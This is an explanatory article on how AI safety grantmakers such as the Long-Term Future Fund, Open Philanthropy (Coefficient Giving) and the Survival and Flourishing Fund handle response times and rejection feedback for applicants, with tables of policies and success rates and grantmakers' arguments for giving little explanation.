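# Rejection feedback and applicant communication at AI safety funders

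## The funders and the path of an application

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Much of it depends on philanthropic grants, many of them small, such as half a year's salary for one researcher or the first money for a new organisation. Funders decline most people who apply for these grants. Rejection feedback is whatever the funder tells a declined applicant beyond the refusal itself, and AI safety funders usually offer a sentence or nothing. Applicants have complained about this in public, often while also complaining about long waits and unclear criteria. Grantmakers, the people who evaluate applications for a funder, mostly reply that their time is scarce and better spent on the next application.

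Many grantmakers and applicants come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good. So even applicants who feel hurt by a rejection tend to argue about whether giving feedback is a good use of grantmakers' time compared with other uses.

### Three funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as one of the donor-supported funds that make up EA Funds, now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It took applications from anyone, including unaffiliated individuals, and EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertises grants from $1,000 to $500,000. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supports projects that build on the principles of effective altruism. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF from February 2021, described its growth in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In 2020 five fund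 managers handled three rounds a year of about 50 applications each. Bergal then opened the fund to applications at any time, and the number of applications multiplied, but the managers still had other jobs and gave the fund roughly three to ten hours a week. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee.

Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has funded AI safety since 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). For much of its history it looked for grantees itself. It said that it used no standard application and that an investigation generally started with a one-hour conversation. It also runs open calls, including one for AI capacity-building (training programmes,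 events, publications) to which both individuals and organisations can apply. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing LTFF, and Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million scheme to match donations to LTFF had reached its limit by December 2023, according to an update under *EA Funds organisational update*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises evaluation rounds and publishes grant recommendations, but other bodies send the money, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, and produced $34.33 million in recommendations, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the S-Process, each Recommender enters a curve for every application, estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far to defer to each Recommender, and software uses both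 sets to calculate the amounts. SFF cannot recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers a grant on someone else's behalf, so a lone researcher had good reason to start with LTFF.

### From submission to payment

Suppose such a researcher asks LTFF in early 2023 for $35,000, about the fund's average grant at the time, to spend six months on a project.

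EA Funds advertises that its application form takes "less than 1h". A fund manager writes in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* that it is meant to take under two hours, not counting planning, and mentions grantees who spent ten minutes. When EA Funds dropped fixed rounds in 2021, it announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)* that it aimed to evaluate most grants within 21 days and all of them within 42. By Bergal's figures, the median response between January 2022 and April 2023 took 29 days, so more than half of applicants waited longer than the 21-day target for most grants. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal called that number very unstable, and the large gap between it and the median suggests that a small number of applicants waited very long. The fund could have given every applicant these figures when they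 applied. Instead, the form carried a warning, at first that the fund might lack the capacity to meet a deadline, and later that people with urgent requests should also apply elsewhere.

The next step is screening, which removes applications that plainly do not belong. One grantmaker gives the example of an application from a homeless shelter. SFF has made this step formal. It guarantees an application a place in a round only if a Speculator, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approves a quick advance called a Speculation Grant. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Its Recommenders must skim the applications that pass, but they are not required to read them more closely. SFF tells applicants whether they passed. LTFF had no comparable step, and a declined applicant could not easily tell whether the project had fallen outside the fund's scope,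 failed at a glance, or lost narrowly after a careful reading.

LTFF's chair then assigned the application to a fund manager. For most applications in 2023, only one manager read the proposal, with Bergal providing a second check. At this point the fund could have sent the researcher a status update saying whether the application had a reader yet. A status update tells an applicant where an undecided application stands and when to expect a decision, and the fund can write one without forming an opinion of the proposal. EA Funds once posted a similar update for all applicants. Its *Evaluation Process Update*, which followed a pause in 2025, announced that LTFF and EAIF were taking registered charities first and that everyone else should allow extra time, but it didn't estimate how much.

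The manager may have questions for the applicant or want to hear from people who know their work. For its capacity-building programmes, Open Philanthropy says it decides case by case whether to send written questions, hold a call or consult outside advisers. It aimed to decide most of these applications within eight weeks, while a 2026 listing of the successor call, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, gives three months for most decisions. An applicant who gets a question about the budget can guess that somebody doubts it. The funder could also state the doubt and what answer would resolve it, while the applicant can still act on it. If the funder consults an adviser instead, the applicant may never learn of the doubt.

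The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team overlapped with LTFF's, describes how it decides on applications in *Our grantmaking process*. A principal investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The application succeeds if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Suppose three managers give our researcher 3, 2 and 2. The average is 2.33, a near miss. Another project gets −2, −1 and 0. Both applicants are declined, though our researcher should perhaps try again in six months. The fund has each applicant's average score and written assessment on file when it declines them, but the process it describes has no step for sharing either with declined applicants. The only notice it mentions goes to successful applicants, along with their paperwork.

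A refusal from SFF would be harder to explain, because no single panel makes the judgement. In 2025, the three Recommenders on a track concerned with freedom recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, while the six on the main track recommended nothing for it. If the freedom track had had three different Recommenders, SFF might have declined the same proposal.

After a favourable decision, an application still has to pass due diligence, the legal and financial checks before money can move. ARM Fund reports that almost all approved applications pass. Due diligence can come long after the decision. In the summer of 2025, EA Funds stopped due diligence and payments for two months while fund managers went on evaluating applications. In response to *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025), an applicant asked which of these activities had stopped and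 how likely an answer by mid-August was. The reply gave no probability because too much depended on capacity. Although it was under more pressure than usual, EA Funds made an unusual offer in that it expected to be able, in many cases, to tell applicants how likely a recommendation was before a final decision.

Payment takes more time after the decision, and a researcher with rent to pay needs to know both dates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows about 20 business days to pay a grant to a charity, plus one to three months if a donor-advised fund has to do its own checks. Open Philanthropy expected to pay American nonprofits within a month of receiving their details, and others more slowly.

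### Four kinds of message

Four different messages could have reached the researcher along the way, and people who argue about "feedback" often run them together.

| Message | What the researcher might hear | What the funder needs in order to send it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The fund will not support this project. | The outcome |
| Its timing | Nobody has read the application yet; expect an answer by mid-June. | A record of where the application stands |
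| The reasons | Two managers doubted that the data would be available. | The evaluators' assessment, in a form fit to send |
| Advice | Run a small pilot first, then ask for three months' money. | A view of the applicant's skills, alternatives and prospects |

Individual feedback consists of reasons and advice, the two things people most often confuse. A reason concerns the proposal as it stood, while advice concerns the applicant's next year, which a part-time fund manager may know very little about. If the managers rejected a researcher for having no publications, a job under an experienced supervisor might still help the researcher more than trying to publish. Some reasons offer the applicant no lesson. Every fund has a funding bar, a level of expected value per dollar below which it refuses applications, and the bar rises when money is short. A project that cleared the bar one year could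 fail the next without having got any worse.

In *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, the founder of a national effective altruism group in Romania complains that EAIF gave no reasons by default and one sentence on request. The essay also quotes an LTFF grantmaker who argues against detailed feedback because changing someone's plans well takes careful attention and several follow-up calls. That argument is about advice and doesn't address the complaint, since a funder could explain its decisions more fully without changing anyone's plans.

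### How many people apply, and how many succeed

A grantmaker at EA Funds gave rough figures for 2023 in a comment under that essay, pulled quickly from the database. They appear here beside Bergal's figures for earlier periods.

| Fund and period | Applications | Funded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| LTFF, 2023 | about 911 | 196 | 22% |
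| EAIF, 2023 | about 492 | 121 | 25% |

On these numbers, the two funds together left more than a thousand applications unfunded in one year. But the same grantmaker explained why a serious applicant's chances were better than the last column suggests. Withdrawn applications count in the total but not among the successes, and applicants often withdraw because another funder has already said yes. EA Funds also refers some applications to other funders. The total also includes irrelevant applications, and the grantmaker thought that spam had increased. Nobody has published the size of these groups. If, for illustration, they made up 150 of LTFF's 911 applications, the success rate for the rest would be 26%.

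A low acceptance rate also doesn't show that a fund is strict. The Future Fund, which the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, accepted something like 4% of applications that year. The grantmaker thought that the fund's bar was, if anything, lower than LTFF's in 2023. Applicants can still use the figures to correct a bad guess. One reader who was thinking of applying to LTFF replied that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower.

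### The closure of LTFF

LTFF no longer takes applications. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, after more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched the same month, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one manager's personal account of the reasons for the closure, with a warning that colleagues might see some of them differently. One reason was that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several funders ran large programmes by 2026. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share evaluators. Part-time managers could not keep up with the fund, and the obvious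 remedy was to go full-time. That did not appeal to the author, who thinks that people who only make grants lose touch with the work and find it hard to form deep views of their own.

The last reason was friction with the fund's host, CEA. Many of the grants that most excited the author went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, and these created legal complications or reputational risks for CEA. Over time, the author had begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could easily handle. The author called this trade-off reasonable for CEA but did not want to keep making it.

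The closure left some applicants without a decision. The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, for existing applications and the first round of Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the successor fund. They promised an answer to everyone with a pending application. If an applicant had agreed to sharing, the managers might also pass the application to the successor fund, even after rejecting it, and they promised to tell the applicant when they did.

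## What funders' policies promise a declined applicant

On their application pages, funders told applicants plenty about when to expect an answer but very little about what a rejection would contain. Open Philanthropy (in some of its calls) and SFF warned applicants in writing not to count on feedback. Other funders mostly didn't mention feedback. LTFF offered much more than the others in one 2019 round, but then withdrew most of what it had offered.

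### LTFF's offer and its retreat

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 and published its managers' reasons for them. Habryka, one of the managers, wrote that funders in effective altruism tended to give little feedback to the organisations they supported or refused, usually for lack of time. Habryka's write-ups therefore included doubts as well as reasons. One recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought such work was very unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems, but was persuaded by Turner's way of working and other researchers' enthusiasm.

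The winners received a frank public assessment. Habryka made the declined applicants two offers. Anyone who asked in the comments under the announcement could get public feedback on their application. Habryka also picked out about seven people for whom direct feedback seemed especially valuable, and promised to email it to them within two weeks without their asking, along with a request to publish it. One of the seven, who had submitted two applications, wrote that they had never seen the public offer. Habryka replied that the email to this group had left it out because it was awkward to invite people to ask for feedback they were already going to get.

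To take up the public offer, an applicant had to reveal on a forum full of possible colleagues and funders that LTFF had turned them down, and let the same people read what was wrong with the plan. Habryka knew this was sensitive and, when a reader asked for a list of the runners-up, would not name declined applicants without checking with them first. Habryka suggested that a future application form could include a consent box.

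This arrangement ended because requests for feedback overwhelmed the managers. By 2023, LTFF offered feedback only on applications where a manager actively wanted to give it. The narrower policy came out incidentally in a forum discussion, where a fund manager was explaining why LTFF could not mentor declined applicants and added that it did offer them one-off feedback on their applications. A reader had understood from the rejection email that the fund had too many applications to provide any feedback. The manager conceded the point and described the new policy.

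LTFF had in effect kept only the private half of the 2019 arrangement. Applicants could no longer get feedback by asking for it, and those who heard nothing more could not tell whether the managers had nothing useful to say or no time to say it. The practice probably depended more on individual managers than on a settled rule, since a manager could forget what the fund's own rejection email contained. Another manager confirmed in 2023 that the fund did not give detailed reasons in most cases, and recalled writing fairly elaborate feedback for one applicant before someone talked them out of sending it.

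In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guest manager at EAIF gave applicants realistic, unofficial advice to prepare for a rejection with useful feedback or a rejection with none, and to treat the second as a signal to rethink, seek comments elsewhere and apply again. The manager also suggested first showing the idea to knowledgeable people who were less busy than the grantmakers, which is sensible for applicants who know such people.

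A rejection could contain very little information. According to hamp, in *hamp's Shortform*, EA Funds turned down an application for a small community-building grant with a generic email. The email also asked the applicant to rate the application process, which would take "just a minute". The applicant, who had volunteered as a community builder for almost a year, wished EA Funds had spent that minute on feedback.

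EA Funds was more forthcoming about timing. On an application page from 2021–22, it restated its three-week and six-week targets for LTFF and invited anyone in a hurry to say so on the form, but it did not mention feedback. On the same page, it gave exact decision dates for the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that still worked in rounds. People who applied by 3 October 2021 would hear by 12 November.

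The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) returned to funding rounds at the start of 2025, partly to give applicants "predictable response timelines". It promised a decision by 31 March to everyone who applied by 15 February, with most of the money to follow by the end of April. People who applied on the last day would wait at most 44 days, slightly longer than the old six-week limit, but they would know the date in advance. The fund also promised to answer everyone already in its queue before 1 February, or at least to tell them how to join the round and when they would hear. Urgent applications could take a faster route with a substantially higher bar. The announcement listed clearer feedback for donors on what their money achieved among the hoped-for benefits, but did not mention giving declined applicants reasons.

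LTFF's managers promised pending applicants a reply and, at the closure, planned to distribute the last of the money in a final round late in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. They had also copied almost all applications whose applicants had agreed to sharing into Lightcone Commons, so those applicants did not have to apply again, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The successor fund could also receive promising applications, so one proposal could be refused up to three times, on three timetables.

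The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time. When EA Funds launched the fund, it made quick and reliable replies one of its top priorities, but declined to set a target in days until it was confident of meeting one. It warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It also plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, that will give response times, break down grants by subject and size, and include sample explanations of why it funded particular projects. Declined applicants may learn something from those examples about what the fund likes. EA Funds has not said whether the reports will also discuss refusals, or whether declined applicants can ask why they were turned down.

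### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy has no single policy on feedback. Each team writes its own terms for each request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications on stated subjects. Two applicants declined in the same month could therefore have applied under quite different feedback terms.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, has the clearest wording. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest (EOI), a short form used to decide who could submit a full proposal. The "Feedback" section began: "We are not planning to provide feedback for EOIs in most instances." Open Philanthropy said it wanted to spend its limited staff time on the most promising proposals and on replying promptly. It planned to answer every EOI, aimed to do so within three weeks, and expected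 most applicants to hear within one.

In 2022 the Future Fund told people who used its expression-of-interest form that it would contact them only if it wanted to explore the idea further, so they could never be sure that the answer was no. People who submitted a full application to its open call could expect a decision, but the fund ruled out detailed feedback for the more than 1,600 it rejected.

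Open Philanthropy's clause covered only the EOI, which the funder suggested should take no more than an hour. It estimated that the full proposal would take another two to six hours, and it aimed to decide within three weeks whether to investigate further. It did not say what it would tell applicants it declined at that stage, after they had done most of the work. Applicants who passed that stage met the staff member investigating their grant and could clarify and change the proposal in conversation.

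The call did offer a good deal of general guidance. Open Philanthropy listed six criteria and said that at the EOI stage it looked mainly at three of them:

- whether the project had a plausible route to reducing catastrophic risk
- the applicant's track record
- the applicant's strategic judgement, meaning roughly the ability to make sound decisions under uncertainty

An applicant with a short CV might correctly guess the reason for their rejection from this list. Applicants would find it much harder to tell from a rejection that gives no reasons that the funder doubted their judgement, and those with poor judgement are presumably the least likely to suspect it.

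On 16 October 2024 Open Philanthropy added a notice that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but warned that it would now reject some expressions of interest and proposals that it would previously have taken forward. This candid notice gave everyone declined from then on a possible explanation unrelated to the quality of their work. But applicants couldn't tell whether it applied to them, because a project that would have gone through in September got the same kind of answer as one that had never stood a chance.

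Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, kept the feedback clause and the three-week target unchanged after the funder's name change. Coefficient Giving said it expected its giving in the area to keep growing but wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps and work on filling them. It said further calls were likely but gave no date. The shift reduces the number of declined applicants without improving the responses they receive. When staff look for grantees themselves, the people they pass over have not applied, so they are not owed a response.

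Open Philanthropy's call for technical research proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), had no feedback clause. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand and urged people to have a "low bar" for applying, even if they were unsure whether they would accept the money. Encouraging speculative applications was bound to increase the number of refusals, though the short form limited the effort each applicant lost.

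In this call, Open Philanthropy also gave applicants a form of feedback before they wrote their proposals. It marked eight of its 21 research areas with a star to show that it was especially eager to fund them, and three with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar. The dagger topics were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. An applicant declined for a proposal on one of these topics therefore had a strong hint about the reason.

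The target date for a final decision changed between versions. At first, Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within roughly two months "of your application". In the later text, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety, the two months began when the funder received the full proposal. If "application" meant the expression of interest (EOI), an applicant who sent one on 1 March, was invited to submit a proposal two weeks later and needed another two weeks to write it could expect a decision around 1 May under the first wording and around 29 May under the second. The later text also said that some applicants had received a "revise and resubmit" reply to their EOI and had until 15 July to resubmit, three months after the general deadline.

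Another team, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building (GCRCB), handled applications for capacity-building money. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* covers evaluation, confidentiality and payment, but not feedback. The team usually aimed for a turnaround of eight weeks, or six in some programmes. Most of its forms let applicants enter an ideal deadline and a hard one. The team considered these when deciding what to read first, but didn't guarantee to meet a deadline much shorter than its normal schedule.

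The most recent of these calls to mention feedback was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, particularly about global catastrophic risks, which closed on 7 February 2026. Coefficient Giving aimed to reply within six to eight weeks and did not plan to give feedback on rejected proposals "in most instances", for much the same reason as in the governance call. This applied to rejected proposals generally, not just to a preliminary form as in the governance call.

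Then Coefficient Giving decided to wind down the fund behind the call. By 25 February, 19 days after the deadline and well before decisions were due, it had updated every applicant on the review. It announced that it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned.

### SFF and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the strictest written rule. According to its FAQ, last updated on 4 March 2026, it offers feedback only to applicants recommended for funding in a main round and "does not provide feedback of any kind" to the others. It also does not advise applicants on which other funders to try. The feedback rule has no qualifier like Open Philanthropy's "in most instances", so it leaves evaluators no room to make exceptions.

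SFF may nevertheless have feedback on file for some declined applicants. In a discussion under Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a commenter speaking for SFF wrote that it asks Recommenders for some positive or negative feedback to organisations they have evaluated. This fits the published rule if SFF passes the feedback on only to successful applicants. Recommenders would then sometimes write comments for organisations that receive no money and never see them. SFF would still have no feedback to send to many other declined applicants, because no Recommender has to evaluate every application.

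SFF tells applicants the outcome of a main round only when it announces its recommendations, six to eight months after the round launches. Most people hear about a Speculation Grant within a few weeks to a month of asking. After the round's deadline, SFF notifies those who did not get one. An applicant without a Speculation Grant is usually out of the main round too, although, according to the same commenter, Recommenders can now admit such an application. SFF does not give reasons for declining a Speculation Grant request or a main-round application.

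SFF encourages every declined applicant to try again. It brings in new Recommenders each year, so different people with different views will probably read a later application. This is useful general guidance, and it is plausible given how far the 2025 panels disagreed about AI Safety Camp. But an organisation that no likely panel would support gets the same encouragement as one that lost narrowly, and it may spend another half-year waiting for the same result.

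Lightcone Commons, which adapts SFF's method, has a faster schedule. People who applied by 22 August 2026 could expect recommendations by about 22 October, and later applicants by about 22 January 2027. Habryka planned a round every three months, with late applications rolling into the next one. A few projects might hear sooner if they appealed to someone funders had authorised to make small grants immediately.

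Habryka's answers to applicants cover eligibility, deadlines and payment but not feedback for the declined. This is a little surprising, because Habryka complained in 2019 about how little feedback funders gave. The platform should generate plenty of it. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and Habryka strongly encourages them to write down their reasons and argue with one another in comments and recorded debates. All the funders and evaluators can see the rankings by default, but Habryka does not say whether applicants can see where their own project ranked or read what evaluators wrote about it.

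### The policies side by side

The last column of the table gives what each funder said it would do. Actual waits were sometimes much longer.

| Funder and programme | Year | What a declined applicant is told about feedback | Stated response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, April round | 2019 | Public feedback on request; private feedback for about seven people | None given with the offer |
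| EA Funds, LTFF application page | 2021–22 | No mention | Within six weeks, typically three |
| LTFF, later practice | By 2023 | Feedback only where a fund manager wants to give it | None given with the rule |
| Long-Term Future Fund, first round of the year | 2025 | No mention | By 31 March for applications received by 15 February |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | 2024 to January 2026 | None on EOIs "in most instances" | Three weeks for an EOI, three more for a full proposal |
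| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | 2025 | No mention; some "revise and resubmit" replies | Two weeks for an EOI, about two months for a decision |
| Open Philanthropy, capacity building | Before the November 2025 renaming | No mention | Eight weeks in most cases, six in some programmes |
| Coefficient Giving, AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | 2026 | None on rejected proposals "in most instances" | Six to eight weeks |
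| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | None "of any kind" | Six to eight months for a round; usually up to a month for a Speculation Grant |
| *Lightcone Commons* | 2026 | No mention | About two months after each deadline |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | 2026 | No mention | Quick replies, with no figure yet |

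## The case for giving little explanation

Funders whose policies explain why they give so little feedback usually cite a shortage of staff time. Several grantmakers have argued more fully, in their own names, that time spent explaining a rejection would do more good elsewhere and that explanations can also do harm. Some of them are unhappy that this reasoning leads to giving so little feedback.

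### Better uses for an hour

Grantmakers who discuss feedback often return to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022). Linch published the essay in May 2022, about four months into working part-time as a guest manager at LTFF. It draws mostly on advice from more experienced grantmakers and concludes that detailed feedback is rarely worth grantmakers' time, especially for declined applicants.

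The argument starts from the claim that the best grants are worth far more than marginal ones (those just above or below the funding bar), and that grantmakers can often tell them apart in advance. Linch quotes one grantmaker who thought the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. Another, who made grants for EAIF, thought the best quarter of those grants produced more than half of their total impact.

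Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, illustrates the same idea with numbers. Suppose a grantmaker finds a new project that can use $1 million and is ten times as good as the funding bar. This adds $9 million of value, after subtracting the $1 million that the money would have produced at the bar. Rescuing a $1 million project that is only 1.5 times as good as the bar adds $500,000, one-eighteenth as much. Feedback to declined applicants mostly produces the smaller kind of gain, because a declined project that improves will usually end up only a little above the bar.

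Funders are also short of time, and the shortage was acute at LTFF because its managers had other jobs. By Linch's account, an extra hour could often improve a decision about thousands of dollars and still not be worth spending. More study won't change the outcome for proposals that are clearly strong or clearly weak. A few of those in between might be very good or very harmful, and these deserve a closer look if it would settle the question. Most would land slightly above or below the bar, where a mistake matters little. An hour spent explaining a decision already made is even harder to justify than an hour that might change one.

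A grantmaker with a free hour also has better options than reading another application. They could persuade a talented person to start a project, advise the strongest grantees, or design a call that attracts better applicants. Linch thought quick comments on rejected applications would seldom be as valuable. Changing someone's plans well takes several calls, and even those would rarely turn a rejected proposal into one of the best.

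Linch liked giving feedback, considered it a basic sign of respect, and was sad to withhold it. But on the consequentialist view that actions should be judged by their results, the people a grant might help matter more than applicants' feelings, so it would be wrong to pass up an excellent grant to treat applicants more fairly. The essay allows one exception, which is that a funder could openly specialise in careful treatment if some applicants strongly preferred it.

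Full-time grantmakers are short of time too. Hazell (2026), who wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* after two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, roughly guesses that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. Hazell expected them to direct more than a billion dollars in 2026, or at least $17 million each. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that probably cleared the bar, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. An hour spent on feedback there could mean that another applicant doesn't get a grant. But a refusal for lack of time is also unusually easy to explain, because the funder can say it had no time to assess the proposal properly, which implies no judgment of the applicant.

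The claim about top grants is harder to check because it rests mainly on grantmakers' own estimates. Stein-Perlman warns that many of the essay's points come from abstract reasoning rather than experience. One of Linch's readers suggested comparing the fund's early ratings of its most promising grants with what those grants achieved. Fifteen months later, retrospective evaluation was still on LTFF's to-do list.

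One way to address the shortage is to find more grantmakers. Michael Plant, a reader of the essay, argued that if grantmakers largely agree about which projects are best, less busy people could make nearly the same choices and have time left for feedback. Another reader asked why such important work was part-time. Linch agreed that Plant's arrangement would probably be an improvement, but thought the extra people would also have better things to do than write feedback, such as making more grants or advising the top grantees. On that reasoning, hiring doesn't make feedback worthwhile until excellent projects start to run out.

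A year later the position had softened a little. In the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) wrote about wanting to give more feedback if LTFF had about three times its capacity. Eight other tasks came first, including finding a new chair, deciding faster, getting more people to read each application, and raising money. One of the eight was feedback for the most promising applicants and grantees, so LTFF did want to give feedback, but only to the people it thought most likely to do something valuable with it.

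### Reasons that are hard to send

Some reasons for rejection would be hard to put in an email even if grantmakers had unlimited time. According to Linch, when LTFF seriously considered a proposal and then rejected it, the usual reason was the applicant's poor fit for the project. The applicant might lack general ability or the particular skills the project needed, or the fund might have misjudged them. Someone who submits a poorly planned research project could be an excellent operations manager, but a research application is unlikely to show that. The fund manager can see that the applicant should probably not do this project, but has no good idea what they should do instead.

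Linch put less weight on fit in the later essay, writing in 2023 that LTFF and other funders rejected projects mainly because they did not expect the results to justify the cost. The two accounts overlap, since the results depend on who does the work. But it is much easier to tell applicants that a project would achieve too little for its cost than that they are not good enough to run it. If the 2023 account is closer to the truth, fewer rejections are too embarrassing to explain than the 2022 essay implies.

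In a discussion under Beckstead's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), a grantmaker called Larks recalled scoring applications for another organisation by making structured estimates of each project's value, and deciding not to share them with applicants. One of the main inputs was how competent the applicants were, and it was awkward to reveal a very low score. A few projects also had such high total scores that almost everyone else would have looked bad on the same scale. A reader suggested leaving out the competence score. That would spare people's feelings, but it would also leave out the reason for some of the refusals.

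Some rejections have no main reason. *Making it easier for decision makers to give feedback* (Low, 2024) describes cases where a decision-maker has several small doubts about a person doing a particular project, which together lead to a rejection though none would be enough alone. If the funder mentions only one or two of these doubts, the applicant is likely to give them too much weight.

The ARM Fund's scoring system, which has a threshold between 2.5 and 3, illustrates the problem. Suppose a proposal would score 3.5 if nobody had any doubts, but five small doubts each take off 0.3. It scores 2.0 and is rejected. The fund tells the applicant about one doubt, that the budget is vague, and the applicant spends a month preparing a detailed one. The proposal then scores 2.3 and is rejected again. The applicant has good reason to feel misled, although the comment about the budget was true. The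 fund could avoid this by writing that it had several small doubts and that no single change would have altered the decision. That explanation would be accurate and quick to write but would give the applicant little to work on.

Other reasons involve third parties. Linch gives disguised examples of rejected proposals, many of them at LTFF. In one, an academic described a line of research as new, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that it was common. In another, an acquaintance in the applicant's general field found that the published work lacked rigour. A third applicant had already received a research grant and produced no results or explanation. Other applicants faced credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. In a field as small as AI safety, an applicant might guess who had supplied a damaging reference even if the funder left the name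 out.

The essay uses these examples to warn new funders and donors that other grantmakers may already have rejected a project for good reason. It also argues that a fund often should not publish its reasons for rejecting people. Some of its arguments, such as the need to keep private information confidential, apply to a private email too. But an email to the applicant need not seem like an attack on someone with less power, or lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement, as a public explanation might. A fund could tell applicants that they produced nothing with an earlier grant, or that their earlier results were mediocre, without exposing a source. The essay calls mediocre earlier results perhaps the most common reason among its examples.

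Linch, the manager who was talked out of sending elaborate feedback to one applicant, later thought that the reasons for not sending it were probably good. Linch also thought LTFF was probably right not to explain most such refusals in even this much detail. The essay does not describe the feedback or the objections to it.

Funders often have written reasons on file, which saves grantmakers from working them out again, but somebody still has to rewrite them for rejected applicants. A reader with experience of large-scale government grantmaking argued to Low that any fund with a systematic record of its reasoning should be able to summarise it for applicants. Low replied that such notes often need a lot of work before they can be shared. This is plausible, since a grantmaker writing to colleagues can be blunt, leave out context and quote confidential references.

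A sentence of feedback that takes a minute to write can take up several people's time if colleagues have to approve it. Low, who works on CEA's community health team and advises EA Funds, finds that applicants sometimes treat one person's opinion as the view of the whole organisation. Each time this happens, Low feels more pressure to say nothing unless the comment is important enough to check with colleagues.

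### Comments that carry too much weight

A funder's comments can also do harm when the applicant takes them too seriously. Grantmakers call this over-updating, which means changing one's plans more than a short comment warrants because a funder made it. For example, if a fund manager tells a researcher that a project might work better as a course, the researcher may take this as a condition of the next grant, even though they could consider and ignore the same remark from a friend.

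Open Philanthropy told its program officers in shared guidance that when it called some activity a good idea, the grantee would occasionally come back with a major proposal for it or shift existing plans towards it. Some did so even though they knew more than the funder and so had good reasons to think the activity was a mistake. Even casual interest could lead someone to put a great deal of work into a plan that Open Philanthropy had never seriously considered funding. It therefore required staff to get approval from grant decision-makers before expressing strong interest to a prospective grantee.

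Grantmakers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, JamesÖz (2026), whose grants include work to help animals, recalls that people listened more closely, agreed more often and laughed at more jokes once JamesÖz had money to give away. A grantmaker in this position may overrate their own advice just as applicants become less willing to question it. Stein-Perlman thinks steering a project is sometimes important, but warns that it can take a lot of work and that doing it badly destroys value. Hazell adds that a grantmaker's poorly worded email can carry more weight than intended.

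Open Philanthropy encouraged its staff to be open by default, to make sure people knew the funding criteria and their real chances of getting money, and to say plainly when a comment was only a passing thought. It believed that false hopes and a lack of trust did more damage than bluntness. The guidance deals mainly with current and prospective grantees, and a declined applicant who wants to reapply has at least as much reason to please the funder. But the guidance supports adding a few words to mark a comment as tentative, rather than leaving applicants to guess.

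It is unknown how often over-updating does serious damage. Low had seen feedback send projects in directions that were not especially good, sometimes because the applicant and the adviser had different ideas of a reasonable response. The reader with government experience called the worry unsupported and asked why it mattered how people responded when the funder had already turned them down. Low answered that applicants may reshape a plan in the hope of approval next time, but conceded that neither essay gives evidence of how often this causes problems, and wondered whether a few cases had led to an overreaction.

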